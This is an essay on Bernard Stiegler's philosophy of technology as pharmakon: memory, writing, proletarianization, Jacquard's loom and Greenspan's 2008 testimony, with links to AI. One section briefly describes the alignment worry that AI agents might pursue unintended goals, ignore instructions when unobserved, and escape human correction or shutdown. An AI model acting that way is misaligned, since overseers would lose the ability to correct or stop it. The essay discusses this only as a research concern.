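# Bernard Stiegler's pharmacology of technology and the risks of artificial intelligence

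## Stiegler's account of humans and their tools, and the alignment community's account of AI risk

Bernard Stiegler (1952–2020) was a French philosopher who wrote about technology, a subject he thought philosophers had neglected since Plato. His central claim is that humans and their tools make each other. He used the word *technics* for the whole range of made things and procedures, from flint axes and writing to software. He considered every technique a *pharmakon*, the Greek word for a drug that can be remedy or poison. *Pharmacology* was his term for studying how a technique harms people, how it helps them, and which practices determine whether it does more harm or good. His later books increasingly applied this method to computing. He feared that people would hand their knowledge over to machines and not get it back, an outcome he called "artificial stupidity".

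The alignment community consists of researchers and organisations who fear that people will lose control of very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They look mainly at what these systems might do, whereas Stiegler looked at what a technique does to the people who live with it.

### From prison to the Centre Pompidou

Stiegler grew up in Sarcelles, outside Paris, the son of a self-taught television engineer. He left school around May 1968, when he was sixteen and a communist. According to Radical Philosophy's obituary, *Bernard Stiegler, 1952-2020*, he later raised goats until a drought ended the farm, and then ran a jazz club where the philosopher Gérard Granel was a regular. When the police drove the club out of business, he started robbing banks. They caught him at his fourth robbery, and he was in prison from 1978 to 1983.

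Stiegler went on a hunger strike and won a cell to himself, where he read the philosopher Edmund Husserl in silence while Granel supervised from a distance his first thesis, on Plato and Marx as thinkers of technology. Twenty years after his release, he said publicly that he had noticed in prison that losing the outside world also takes away a person's inner life, so the prisoner has to rebuild both. Much of his philosophy seems to generalise this remark to say that what people take to be inside them depends on things outside them.

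According to The Philosophical Salon, an online magazine, Stiegler first met Jacques Derrida in October 1982, during a period out of prison. Derrida was already famous for deconstruction, a way of reading that shows how the two sides of an opposition, such as speech and writing, depend on each other. Derrida supervised Stiegler's doctorate from 1986. The thesis became the first volume of *Technics and Time* (1994), and two more volumes followed in 1996 and 2001. Stiegler also ran institutions, including IRCAM, the Paris centre for research in music and acoustics. In 2006 he set up the Institut de recherche et d'innovation at the Centre Pompidou, where his colleagues built software for annotating films and texts. Critics who called him a Luddite tended to overlook that work. He died in August 2020, aged 68.

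### What Epimetheus forgot

Greek philosophers distinguished natural things, such as plants, which have the source of their growth inside them, from made things, such as beds, which do not. On this view, the only questions to ask about a made thing are what it is for and whether it serves that purpose. Stiegler objected that this overlooks how tools develop through a history that no single user plans, and how their users change along with them. Ross (2020), in *A Summary of Bernard Stiegler, Technics and Time, 1*, concludes that humanity cannot simply be the subject of that history, with technology as its object.

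To explain why, Stiegler went back to a myth. In Plato's *Protagoras*, the sophist Protagoras tells how two brothers, Prometheus and Epimetheus, had to equip the mortal creatures before they came up into the light. Epimetheus asked to hand out the equipment, and he gave each species something to compensate for what it lacked. Weak animals got speed, small ones got wings or burrows, and the species that others would eat got many young. He also gave out fur and hides against the winter, and hooves and claws for the feet. But he used up his stock before he reached humans, who were still "naked, unshod, unbedded, unarmed" (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation). Prometheus had nothing left to give them, so he stole fire and skill in the arts for them from the gods Hephaestus and Athena.

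In *Technics and Time, 1* (1994; English translation 1998), Stiegler contrasted a bird's wings, which are part of its body, with fire, which is external to the people who use it. He concluded from this difference that humans have no qualities of their own and live by prostheses, in the literal Greek sense of things placed in front. On his reading, humans had this lack from the start, rather than being complete before they picked up tools, and speech, religion and politics all developed around the equipment that made up for it. He also warned, in a point that bears directly on intelligent machines, that nothing guarantees that the qualities people produce will remain human qualities; they "may rather become those of technics". Fire, too, is only on loan to people. It serves the household while they control it, but when it escapes their control they see how little power they have.

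In the rest of Plato's story, the arts kept people alive but did not teach them to live together. When people founded cities, they wronged one another and scattered again. Zeus then sent Hermes to bring them justice and respect. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, as the arts had been distributed, with one doctor serving many patients. Zeus told him to give everyone a share. People thus gained technical power before political wisdom, which, unlike technical skill, cannot be left to a few experts. Stiegler emphasized this order, arguing that people need politics because technics has left them without a settled nature.

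### Memory in flint, organs outside the body

Stiegler turned to the French prehistorian André Leroi-Gourhan for evidence about human origins, which a myth cannot provide. Johnson (2022), in *The Prehistory of Technology*, places Stiegler's reading of Leroi-Gourhan's *Gesture and Speech* (1964–5) at the structural centre of *Technics and Time, 1*. Leroi-Gourhan began by attacking Rousseau's picture of an original human who was complete in body and mind and lacked only culture and society. He argued that the human line developed by exteriorisation, the steady transfer of functions, including memory, from the body to things outside it.

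Stiegler reworked this into a scheme of three kinds of memory. Genes carry the memory of the species, and the nervous system carries what an individual learns in its lifetime. Artifacts and language carry the third kind, which he called epiphylogenetic because individual experience accumulates in it across generations. He argued that without this third kind, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. A knapped flint outlasts its maker, and whoever picks it up can learn something from its shape about how to make another. He overstated this difference, since songbirds and chimpanzees also pass on learned behaviour by imitation. But imitation requires a living model, whereas people can learn from a text or tool without ever meeting its maker.

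He also proposed that stone tools helped steer the evolution of the brain. Early humans lived in surroundings that their tools had altered, and those surroundings favoured some changes in the cortex over others, so the tools and the cortex developed together. Stiegler presented this as a hypothesis and noted that it does not require anyone to inherit acquired characteristics. Nothing about present-day AI depends on it, because the stock of recorded knowledge, and what each person learns from it, can change within a decade, which is too short a time for human brains to evolve around chatbots.

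Late in his career, Stiegler recast the idea in terms taken from the mathematical biologist Alfred Lotka. Ross (2021), in *Psychopolitical Anaphylaxis*, explains Lotka's "exosomatic evolution" as the growth of organs that extend outside the body and that the organism needs to survive. Stiegler (2020), in *Nanjing Lectures 2016–2019*, used *exosomatization* as another name for technics and dated its beginning to between two and three million years ago. Bishop (2022), in *Bernard Stiegler and the Internation Project*, sums up Stiegler's view as the claim that artificiality is natural for human beings.

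Calling a tool an organ implies that people cannot simply put it down, and that it can harm them as an organ can harm the body it belongs to. Stiegler therefore proposed a "general organology" that would study three things together: the organs of the body, artificial organs, and the social organisations that set the terms of their use. For a smartphone, these are the eyes and thumbs, the phone, and the school that permits or bans it.

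People and their tools change each other. Radical Philosophy describes this as a spiral, in which people master a tool, see how to improve it, and change again as they learn to use the improved version. Someone who can only consume a sealed device no longer takes part in this process, and Stiegler called the resulting loss of knowledge *proletarianization*. Derrida doubted the wider scheme and did not believe that a driver "reads" and "writes" a car as an author does a book. His doubt seems fair for cars. It has less force for machines that record and play back, and Stiegler's most careful argument concerns one of these machines.

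### One record, two hearings

In lectures he gave in 1905, Husserl, the founder of phenomenology (the study of experience as people live it), asked how anyone can hear a melody when only one note sounds at a time. If each note dropped out of the mind when it stopped, a listener would hear a series of sounds but no tune. Husserl answered that the note just past stays in the mind while the listener hears the present one, which he called *primary retention*. *Secondary retention* is ordinary memory, such as recalling the tune the next morning. Stiegler added *tertiary retention*, which is memory held in an object outside the body, such as a score, a book, a database or a gramophone record.

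Suppose a listener plays a record of a song for the first time. She follows the voice and does not notice a short bass figure in the opening bars until it returns, much louder, at the end. When she plays the record again, she notices the figure at once and hears the opening as a preview of the ending.

The groove is unchanged apart from a little wear, so the difference must lie in the listener, who now remembers the first hearing. Stiegler (2014) explains in *Organology of Dreams and Archi-Cinema* that the primary retentions of the first hearing have become secondary retentions, or memories. These supply the criteria by which she selects what to retain when she hears the same sounds again. They also supply her expectations, which Husserl called protentions.

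The example requires a recording because, as Lindberg (2024) points out in *Blockbusters and the Art House Cinema of Consciousness*, only a recording preserves exactly the same stretch of music. Two concerts would also sound different to her, but the musicians would have played differently, and a printed score does not fix every detail of a performance. The phonograph of 1877 let people hold the music constant and observe the change in themselves.

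Stiegler concluded from this that no perception is free of imagination. Husserl had kept the two apart, assigning primary retention to perception and secondary retention to imagination. The two hearings do not prove Stiegler's claim, because a follower of Husserl could grant that they differ and reply that the listener retained the same notes both times but attended to them differently. The dispute hardly matters for an argument about technology, because on either view what she takes from the song depends on what she already remembers.

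Repetition can go well or badly, even with the same record. A listener may come to hear only what she expects, noticing the song less with each playing until she stops noticing it at all. Or the song may stir unsettled memories, and she finds more in it each time. Stiegler called the habits behind the first response *stereotypes* and the memories behind the second *traumatypes*.

In the Nanjing lectures he compressed the whole account into a formula:

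A = R3 (R/P)

A is attention, R is the mind's retentions (its memories), and P is its protentions (its expectations). R3 is tertiary retention, the recording through which memories and expectations combine. The formula is shorthand that nobody can calculate with, but it shows that Stiegler saw R3 as the point of leverage, because changing R3 also changes how R and P combine.

### Who chooses the recordings

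Some of the listener's memories come from her own life, and many come from records such as books, films and broadcasts, including accounts of events that took place before her birth. She will use all of them to select from whatever she hears next. Anyone who decides which recordings people encounter, how often and in what order therefore also supplies some of the criteria by which those people will later perceive and judge, and never has to interfere with the moment of perception itself.

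People who own records choose much of what they listen to, but in broadcasting a few people choose what millions watch at the same hour. Lindberg explains that this troubled Stiegler because he thought television synchronises minds, since people who have watched the same programmes carry similar memories and come to select in similar ways. Stiegler also had political precedents in mind, including Walter Benjamin's concern about how radio had helped Italian fascism.

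The argument establishes that media can influence people, but not how strongly. That would have to be measured for each medium. Stiegler himself wrote that technical supports condition thinking without determining it, and that no two people hear the same music, because each brings a different past to it. Lindberg also finds the account lopsided, because Stiegler accepted in principle that every medium can have a healing use but wrote far more about the damage.

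### An organ or an agent

*Alignment* is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Members of the alignment community work in universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and AI companies, and they share the belief that misdirected or uncontrollable AI could cause a catastrophe. They worry mainly about AI agents, which are systems that choose their own steps towards a goal. An agent might pursue something its makers did not intend, and might be so capable that people could no longer correct or stop it. Alignment researchers call this *loss of control*.

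AI could be an organ that changes its users, an agent that may escape their control, or both. To test the first description, researchers have to study what people can still do when the system is switched off, and to test the second, what the system does when it could get away with ignoring its instructions.

Stiegler died two years before the release of ChatGPT, so applying his account of retention to chatbots means extending it, and the fit is imperfect. A language model resembles tertiary retention on a grand scale, because developers build it from an enormous stock of recorded text, but it does not produce the same output each time. The listener at the turntable could trace the change to herself because the record stayed the same. A person who asks a chatbot the same question twice may get two different answers, and cannot so easily tell whether she or the chatbot has changed.

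Still, the two accounts are connected, because alignment researchers take what people intend as their target, and Stiegler thought people form their intentions partly out of recordings. If he was right, an AI system that writes more and more of what people read will help form the intentions its makers check it against. It could do everything its users ask while changing what they ask for. People also need to understand the work a system does in order to correct it when it goes wrong, and those who handed that work over years ago may no longer understand it.

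## Writing as poison and remedy, from Plato to Stiegler

The fear that people lose the knowledge they hand over to a device is much older than computers. Plato gave it its classic form in the *Phaedrus*, a fourth-century BC dialogue about love and rhetoric, where the device is the alphabet. Stiegler took the word *pharmakon* from this dialogue, which he read by way of Derrida, and writing remained the example Stiegler knew best.

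### The king's verdict on letters

Late in the dialogue, Socrates tells a story about Theuth, an Egyptian god who invented arithmetic, geometry, astronomy, draughts, dice and, most important of all, letters. Theuth took his inventions to Thamus, the king of Egypt, and urged him to share them with the people. Thamus judged them one by one, praising some and criticizing others. When they came to letters, Theuth said he had discovered a *pharmakon* of memory and wisdom that would make the Egyptians wiser and improve their memories.

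Thamus replied that the ability to invent an art is different from the ability to judge its effect on the people who use it, and that Theuth was too fond of his own creation to judge it. He said that people who learn letters would stop practising their memory, because they would trust marks that are no part of themselves. In the translation on Perseus, an online library of classical texts, he tells Theuth, "You have invented an elixir not of memory, but of reminding". He also complained that pupils who read a great deal without a teacher would seem to know many things but would know very little, and would be hard to get along with.

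Thamus relied on a distinction between two ways of remembering. *Anamnesis* is recollection from within, as when a student can work out a geometrical proof for herself. A University of Hawaii guide to the dialogue connects it with the dialogue's earlier myth of the soul as a charioteer trying to glimpse eternal truths. *Hypomnesis* is being reminded by an external mark, as when a student knows which page the proof is on.

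Socrates then adds his own objections. He compares texts to paintings, whose figures look alive but stay silent when questioned. A reader who asks a text what it means gets the same words again. (Chatbots have changed this, since people can question them, but the complaint about memory still applies.) Texts also reach both people who understand them and people who don't, and their authors aren't there to correct misreadings. Socrates prefers speech that a teacher has "written with intelligence in the mind of the learner", because the learner can defend it.

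Socrates still accepts some uses of writing. He says a farmer may force a few seeds into bloom in eight days for fun, but sows his real crop in suitable ground and waits eight months. Similarly, a thinker may write for amusement, and to store up reminders for his old age and for others on the same path. On this view, writing is harmless for people who already know what the text is about.

### Derrida and the memory that never was

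Derrida's "Plato's Pharmacy", published in 1968 and reprinted in a book in 1972, emphasizes a problem that every translator of the passage faces. Theuth and Thamus both describe writing with the word *pharmakon*, which can mean either cure or poison. The Perseus translator chose "elixir", and Reginald Hackforth, whose version appears in *Plato on Writing*, chose "recipe". Neither English word suggests danger. Derrida called the Greek word *undecidable* and held that nobody can fix its meaning as cure or poison without suppressing something in the text.

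Derrida's larger target was the opposition between living memory and reminders. Thamus treats memory as something whole and internal that writing damages from outside. But a memory that needed no help would have everything present to it at once and would never have to recall anything. Human memory is limited, so people recall absent things through signs such as names, images and rhymes, and any sign can become separated from what it stands for. A singer who has never seen a letter can recite hundreds of lines because he relies on metre and stock phrases learned from other singers. Derrida calls such an aid a *supplement*. It fills a gap that was there from the start, though it looks like an addition to something already complete. The artist Grégory Chatonsky concludes in *Les deux pharmakon / The Two Pharmakon* that the pure memory Plato wanted to protect never existed. Plato's own wording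 helps Derrida, because Socrates describes the good kind of speech as *written* in the learner's mind.

The argument about memory seems right to me­mory's critics and defenders alike, but less follows from it than Derrida's admirers sometimes suppose.

All memory may need supports, but the supports differ in their effects. A singer who relies on metre still has to exercise memory, whereas someone reading from a page does not. Thamus does not deny that writing is an effective drug, but he argues that it helps with reminding rather than memory. People can investigate whether he is right without settling what the Greek word *pharmakon* means.

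### How a poison becomes a remedy

In 2020, the last year of his life, Stiegler discussed Derrida's essay in a long interview, which Heidenreich and Weber-Stein (2024) reproduce in *Bernard Stiegler*. He called the essay magnificent but not sufficient. In his view, Derrida was right that nobody can criticise writing from outside it, but he had nothing positive to say about the pharmakon. For Stiegler, "the decisive question is how to transform a poison into a remedy".

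In a text on e-flux, Stiegler describes pharmacology as preparation for a *therapeutics*, the way a particular society at a particular time adopts its techniques and makes them part of common life. He connects this with political economy, so his therapeutics involves laws, schools and industries as well as good habits.

Stiegler distinguished *adoption* from *adaptation*, using the example of morphine. An experienced person adopts the drug by taking it for a short time, at the right dose, to relieve pain, while an inexperienced person merely adapts to it and may become addicted. Because adoption takes time, he was very worried by how fast companies release new digital products.

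He also told his interviewers that "tool" refers to an object and "pharmakon" to a relationship. An unskilled labourer can use a hammer without being changed by it, but years of working with one change a mason's body and mind. Even a theory can be a pharmakon. A Marxist may use Marx to find his way in the world and later turn the theory into an ideology without changing a word of it.

According to Stiegler, knowledge makes the difference between poison and remedy. He meant both expertise, such as that of a doctor who warns against a drug, and the knowledge that cooks, athletes and parents gain from experience, which he called *savoir*. He took an example from the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott, who wrote about the small child's attachment to a teddy bear. The child needs the attachment for a while, and a good enough mother can tell when it is time to leave the bear behind, even though no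 rule can determine when that is.

*The Politics of Digital Pharmacology* (Heidenreich and Weber-Stein, 2022) finds a precedent in Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who thought that civilisation had made people ill and that they had to look for the cure in the cause. When the encyclopaedist d'Alembert proposed a theatre for Geneva, Rousseau objected that it would teach the citizens vanity and pretence. But he judged the theatre by the people who would attend it, and also wrote that "when the people are corrupt, spectacles are good for them".

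Rousseau and Stiegler both thought that technical, social and psychological changes destabilise one another, and both saw private suffering as a symptom of a social illness. For Rousseau the symptom was vanity, and for Stiegler it was addiction and scattered attention. Both feared that people would lose the ability to form their own desires. They hesitated between two kinds of remedy. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein call using the harmful thing more skilfully homeopathic, and countering it with something opposed to it allopathic. An allopathic example is limiting children's screen time to leave room for printed books.

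Rousseau blamed society at large, while Stiegler singled out the businesses that make money by capturing attention. Stiegler also argued that techniques take hold of behaviour through what he called *grammatization*, which breaks a continuous activity into separate units that people or machines can reproduce. The alphabet does this to speech. His *For a Neganthropology* treats writing as one stage of this process and the machine tool as another.

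### Four questions, put to writing

Stiegler left no checklist. He compared pharmacology to the casuistry of the Jesuits, who settled hard moral questions case by case. But his analyses can be reconstructed as four questions about any technique:

1. What do people exteriorise, that is, move out of their minds and bodies into the technique?
2. Which abilities do they then stop exercising, and so risk losing?
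3. What can they now do, alone or together, that they could not do before?
4. Which practices and institutions get them to take the knowledge back in?

When people write, they exteriorise words and the knowledge those words carry. The philosopher Anne Alombert (2024) points out in *Panser les écrans et les esprits* that they can then preserve this knowledge across generations.

The most obvious loss is learning by heart. Stiegler's interviewers remarked that their grandparents' generation knew dozens, if not hundreds, of poems. That fits Thamus's prediction, but it is an anecdote, and those grandparents could read. Nobody can measure whether Greeks who learned their letters remembered less overall. Alombert describes a subtler loss, arguing that stored knowledge becomes a poison when people neither recall it nor interpret and transform it for themselves. She finds the same worry in Immanuel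 Kant, who warned in 1784 that a book can take the place of a reader's own understanding. Such a reader may lose his judgement even if he remembers every word.

Among the benefits of writing, Stiegler emphasized law. He argued that alphabetic writing made possible both positive law, which people enact and set down, and *isonomy*, or equality before the law. When only elders remember a rule, other people have to take their word for it. If the rule is carved on a public wall, any citizen who can read can check a ruling against the text. Writing did not bring about isonomy by itself, however. Oligarchs ruled Corinth for most of the classical period, even though it also had an alphabet.

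Institutions therefore matter a great deal. Alombert notes that citizens could use writing for reasoned debate, while sophists could use it to manipulate people. Michel Foucault, the historian of prisons and clinics, saw school mainly as a place that instils discipline. Stiegler agreed that it instils discipline, but thought it was also a system of care because it passes knowledge from one generation to the next. Shared reading in a classroom answers Socrates' complaint that a text cannot explain itself, because a teacher is there to take questions and the pupils have to defend their readings against one another.

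Some institutions that grow up around reading do not have this effect. Stiegler recalled that priests used to tell people what they might read, and that well into the twentieth century parents warned children not to lose themselves in books. Heidenreich and Weber-Stein borrow Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that there can be no private language and argue that there can be no private pharmacology either. A person can resolve to read more carefully, but others must first teach her to read.

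Writing is an easy case in one respect, because we have more than two thousand years of results. Stiegler admitted that the long-term effects of a new technique often become clear only in hindsight. For a recent technique, the second question has at best a provisional answer, and the fourth requires experiments.

### Why it is neither dual use nor dose

Policymakers call a technology *dual-use* when it can serve both peaceful and hostile purposes. A centrifuge can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. On this view, the technology is neutral and the danger lies in the intentions of whoever has it, so the obvious response is to control who gets it.

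A pharmakon can harm a well-meaning person while working as its maker intended. Someone who writes down a telephone number preserves it but no longer makes the effort to learn it. Writing the number down causes both the benefit and the loss, so keeping writing tools from people with bad intentions would not prevent the loss. But Stiegler's approach has little to offer against deliberate misuse, such as forgery or building a weapon, where the dual-use view is the better guide.

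Dose does not capture the idea either. Rousseau relied on the physician Paracelsus's maxim that the dose alone makes a substance a poison or a remedy, and Stiegler often spoke of doses too. But two pupils who spend the same two hours with the same book can be affected differently if one copies out passages and the other argues with the author in the margin. A drug can also change the person who has to judge how much of it is enough. Someone who has read very little for years, for example, may not notice what she is missing.

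### If everything is a pharmakon

Stiegler told his interviewers that "everything can be a pharmakon", including husbands and wives. A sceptic may reply that everyone already knew everything has good and bad sides, and that a claim true of everything doesn't explain any particular case.

This is a fair reply to Stiegler's broadest statements, but his account of writing is more specific. It implies that a technique will by default harm the ability it takes over, whereas the remedy takes organised effort. Both claims would be false of a technique whose heavy users did just as well as before when it was taken away, even though nobody had trained them to. Spectacles seem to be an example, since wearing them does not make people worse at seeing without them. So it would be better to restrict the claims to techniques that take over something people would otherwise practise, a large class that includes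 writing.

Heidenreich and Weber-Stein also objected that, although caffeine and heroin can both be misused, surely something in the substances themselves differs. Stiegler answered that effects depend on circumstances and that no pharmakon, not even the atomic bomb, is bad in itself. He doubted that bebop would have been possible without heroin, and named John Coltrane among the musicians who used it. Coltrane is a poor example, because he gave up heroin in 1957 and made his most celebrated records afterwards. Stiegler could have conceded that some techniques are much harder to adopt than others and kept the rest of his theory.

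Stiegler's criterion of knowledge is circular if knowledge is whatever turns a poison into a remedy and the only sign of knowledge is that the poison has become a remedy. Testing the knowledge separately avoids this problem. For instance, Thamus could have asked readers to explain an argument with the book closed and to answer an objection that is not in it.

### Who examines the doctor?

Chatonsky criticizes the position from which Stiegler speaks. Derrida thought his own essay, like any piece of writing, was a pharmakon that might cure readers of a dogma or harden into a new one. Chatonsky argues that Stiegler instead set himself up as a doctor with a stable method, who tells the healthy uses of technology from the sick ones and prescribes accordingly. Chatonsky calls this stance pastoral, after Foucault's account of the shepherd who leads a flock to salvation. It also brings back the idea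 of a person as master of his tools, which Derrida had tried to undermine. Chatonsky calls the whole move a "fertile betrayal", fertile because it made Derrida's idea politically useful.

However, he doubts his own charge. On rereading Stiegler, he finds that Stiegler repeatedly admits every therapy is itself a pharmakon. He wonders whether people in a burning house should go on analysing the undecidability of fire. He also notices that he has taken the same superior position in judging Stiegler.

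The interview supports these doubts. In it, Stiegler said that pharmacological knowledge "not only can, but always will become a pharmakon itself", and that some of Derrida's followers had become almost intoxicated with his style. He also called sovereignty an illusion and held that people can at best take care of a dependence they cannot escape. These statements are hard to reconcile with a belief in mastery, so the charge that he exempted his own method from suspicion fails.

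A weaker version of it still holds. Stiegler also said in the interview that the whole planet was intoxicated, and a diagnosis that broad leaves little room for the possibility that someone who feels well may be right. Thamus had the same difficulty because he judged writing before any Egyptian had tried to read, though he was right that its inventor should not be the only judge. Rousseau trusted experts and wanted an academy to regulate the influence of the arts and sciences.

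Stiegler preferred another model, Alcoholics Anonymous, which he knew from the work of the anthropologist Gregory Bateson. Its members stay sober partly by helping other alcoholics to stop drinking, so the people who give the treatment also need it. He said, without giving a source, that this worked four times better than hospitals. The model meets Chatonsky's objection, because no member has authority over the others. But members have already agreed that alcohol is their problem, while people who use the same technology often disagree about whether it has harmed them.

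## How machines take over skill: the loom, the factory and Alan Greenspan

Stiegler thought that the loss Plato feared from the alphabet happened again in the factory, where workers who tended machines stopped practising their trades. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he called both losses *proletarianization* and credited Socrates with noticing the risk first.

### The pin-maker and the automaton

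Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a pin workshop. One man draws out the wire, another straightens it, a third cuts it, and so on through about eighteen operations. Ten men working this way could make 48,000 pins a day, while an untrained man on his own might not manage twenty. Later in the book, in a chapter on public spending, Smith described what such work does to the worker. A man who spends his life on a few simple operations never has to think his way out of a difficulty. He therefore loses the habit of thinking and becomes "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become", a condition Smith called a torpor of the mind.

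Smith blamed the division of labour rather than machinery, since a workshop can divide work using only hand tools. He thought the damage was avoidable, and wanted the public to help pay for parish schools where labourers' children would learn to read, write and count.

Stiegler borrowed Smith's word "torpor" for the stupefaction that he thought every major technological change produces. The word fits only loosely, because Smith was describing a labourer dulled by work that never changes, whereas Stiegler meant people stunned by change that is too fast.

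Karl Marx wrote about this subject in his notebooks of 1857–58, later published as the *Grundrisse*. In the pages now known as the "Fragment on Machines", he discussed Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system who had described the factory as a "vast automaton". Marx observed that a chisel does nothing without the carpenter's skill, whereas in an automatic system of machinery the skill is in the machine, and the worker stands beside it watching for faults. That skill comes from science and from the accumulated know-how of a whole society, which Marx called the *general intellect*. He described locomotives, telegraphs and spinning machines as "organs of the human brain, created by the human hand". Such passages help explain why Stiegler told his students in Nanjing that Marx and Engels were the first thinkers of exosomatization.

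On this account, the worker at the machine loses knowledge even as society's knowledge grows. But Marx also saw a benefit in machines, which could reduce the hours of labour a society needs and give people free time to educate themselves.

### From a gesture to a punched card

Stiegler used the term "grammatization" for the process that transfers a skill to a machine. It breaks a worker's movements into separate, repeatable units, as the alphabet does with speech. Weaving is the standard example.

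In woven cloth, lengthwise threads (the warp) cross sideways threads (the weft). To weave a flower into silk, someone has to lift a different set of warp threads each time the shuttle carries the weft across. In eighteenth-century Lyon, an assistant called a drawboy did this by pulling bundles of cords while the weaver threw the shuttle. In the 1740s, Jacques de Vaucanson built a loom that lifted the threads automatically. Joseph-Marie Jacquard drew on this design for the machine he introduced in 1804.

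The coding starts away from the loom. A designer copies the flower onto squared paper, on which each column stands for a warp thread and each row for one pass of the shuttle. The curve of a petal becomes a staircase of filled and empty squares. A card-cutter then punches one card for each row, with a hole for every thread that has to rise. He laces the cards into a chain and hangs it on the loom.

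At each pass, the mechanism presses the next card against a set of needles, each connected to a hook that can lift a thread. If the card has a hole in front of a needle, the hook stays where it is, and a rising bar catches it and lifts the thread. If the card is solid there, the needle pushes the hook out of the bar's way and the thread stays down. The weaver then throws the shuttle.

After that, nobody at the loom has to know the pattern. The owner can reuse the cards, copy them, or send them to another town. In Stiegler's terms, the chain of cards is a tertiary retention, like a gramophone record, but it reproduces movements instead of sounds. In 1839 a Lyon firm wove a silk portrait of Jacquard from about 24,000 cards.

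Jacquard's punched cards captured less of the craft than the story suggests. They replaced the drawboy, but the weaver still had to keep the tension even and mend broken threads. The drawboy's job was exhausting, and probably few people missed it. Lyon's silk weavers remained skilled artisans for decades after his loom was introduced. When they revolted in 1831, they demanded a minimum price for their cloth.

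### Why a banker can be a proletarian

For Marx and Engels, a proletarian was someone who owned no means of production and had to live by selling labour. Stiegler's *For a new critique of political economy* redefined the proletarian as someone who has lost their knowledge and memory to machines. This definition covers both manual workers and so-called creative workers in the information industries. Van Daal's master's thesis on Stiegler and finance quotes his statement that "The proletariat is not the working class".

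Van Daal traces the change to Gilbert Simondon, a French philosopher of technology, who thought alienation had more to do with people's relation to machines than with relations between classes. Simondon had already remarked that bankers could be as alienated from the machine as factory workers. On this view, a well-paid engineer who runs software she cannot explain is closer to being a proletarian than a poor farmer who knows his land.

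Stiegler and Ars Industrialis, the association he co-founded, held that workers became poor in the first place because they had lost their know-how. This is plausible, since once a machine does the skilled work, an employer can hire almost anyone to tend it, and experienced workers can no longer bargain.

Britain's handloom weavers don't fit this account neatly. When power looms spread in the 1820s and 1830s, the weavers could still weave as well as before, but they became destitute because the mills sold cloth more cheaply. The market price of their skill collapsed before the skill itself died out, so a theory concerned only with knowledge doesn't account for people like them.

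### Producers, consumers, experts

Manche (2021), in *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, dates Stiegler's division of proletarianization into three kinds to the first volume of his *Symbolic Misery* (2004). Stiegler assigned each kind to a century and, in later work, to a type of recording.

In the nineteenth century, producers lost *savoir-faire*, knowledge of how to make and do things, to the mechanical traces built into machines. In the twentieth, consumers lost *savoir-vivre*, knowledge of how to live, to radio, television and the marketing that came with them. Stiegler's example in Nanjing was bringing up a child. Parents hand on a way of living, which the child alters and passes on to friends and family. Broadcasters compete for the attention that this upbringing requires, and he thought they had pursued ever younger audiences, from teenagers in the 1960s to infants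 by the end of the century.

This second loss is the hardest to check, because nobody measured how well families in 1900 knew how to live. Some of that knowledge was also worth losing, such as how a husband could make his wife obey him.

Finally, in the twenty-first century, experts lose theoretical knowledge to digital systems. In the interview *Digital knowledge, obsessive computing, short-termism and need for a negentropic Web*, Stiegler (2016) said that the digital revolution was now doing to academic knowledge and the sciences what earlier industrial revolutions had done to manual workers and consumers.

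The scheme oversimplifies the history, since computers were taking over machinists' work long before 2000. But the third stage matters most for AI, because it would mean that the people everyone else relies on to catch a system's mistakes no longer understand it. Stiegler's favourite evidence for this stage was the testimony of one witness, Alan Greenspan.

### What Greenspan told Congress

Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, from 1987 to 2006 and generally trusted financial firms to police one another. On 23 October 2008, about five weeks after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, he testified before a committee of the US House of Representatives.

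In a lecture at Durham University in January 2015, Stiegler said that the loss of knowledge had become so widespread that it had reached even Greenspan, "as he himself stated" on that day. In a note to *For a Neganthropology*, Stiegler wrote that Greenspan defended himself by arguing that nobody can theorize any longer in an automated financial economy, and that Greenspan inferred from this that he had had no responsibility to act.

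In his opening statement, transcribed in the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *The Financial Crisis and the Role of Federal Regulators* (2010), Greenspan traced the crisis to worldwide demand for securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with poor credit. Lenders lowered their standards to meet this demand. The firms that packaged the loans sold them on so quickly that they had no reason to check the borrowers, and the buyers accepted the credit agencies' ratings uncritically. He added that the banks' risk models had failed because their data generally covered only the past two decades, "a period of euphoria". With data from periods of stress, banks would have had to hold much more capital.

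That is a theory, whatever its merits, and Greenspan used it to propose that firms that package loans should have to keep a meaningful share of them.

The committee's chairman, Henry Waxman, then asked him where he had made a mistake. Greenspan answered that he had presumed banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their own shareholders. This "critical pillar" of free markets had failed, he said, and "I still do not fully understand why it happened". When Waxman pressed him about his ideology, Greenspan conceded that he had found a flaw in his model of how the world works. He said the flaw had shocked him because he had forty years of evidence that the model worked exceptionally well.

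Greenspan did not blame automation when Waxman asked why he had not used his powers against abusive subprime lending. He said he had expected a subcommittee of the Federal Reserve's board to make proposals, and that he had seen his job as carrying out the will of Congress.

These exchanges do not support Stiegler's reading. Greenspan admitted that he had believed a false theory for decades, which is different from having known something and lost it to a machine. Stiegler's note also connects Greenspan's dogmas with Bernard Madoff's becoming chairman of the NASDAQ stock exchange and with the decision not to rescue Lehman. Greenspan had little to do with either, since the Federal Reserve does not choose NASDAQ's chairman and he had been out of office for more than two years when Lehman failed.

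Greenspan's testimony contains a better example, though Stiegler did not use it. Greenspan said that the bank loan officers he had known understood their borrowers' risks far better than the regulators did. When banks began selling their loans on, ratings replaced that judgement, and fewer people had to exercise it. The risk models also fit Stiegler's account of recorded memory, because they contained data from twenty good years and people who relied on them expected those conditions to continue.

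Even here, lenders may instead have kept the skill and stopped using it because carelessness was profitable. The fund manager Michael Burry read the documents behind mortgage securities and bet against the securities, so the knowledge was available to anyone willing to do the reading.

Van Daal also cites the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. Two of its directors, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton, won the Nobel prize in economics in 1997 for their work on pricing options. A year later, fourteen banks and brokerages had to rescue the fund with $3.6 billion. But Scholes and Merton had helped to invent the theory behind such models, so it is hard to say that the models had deprived them of it, and they seem instead to have trusted the theory too much.

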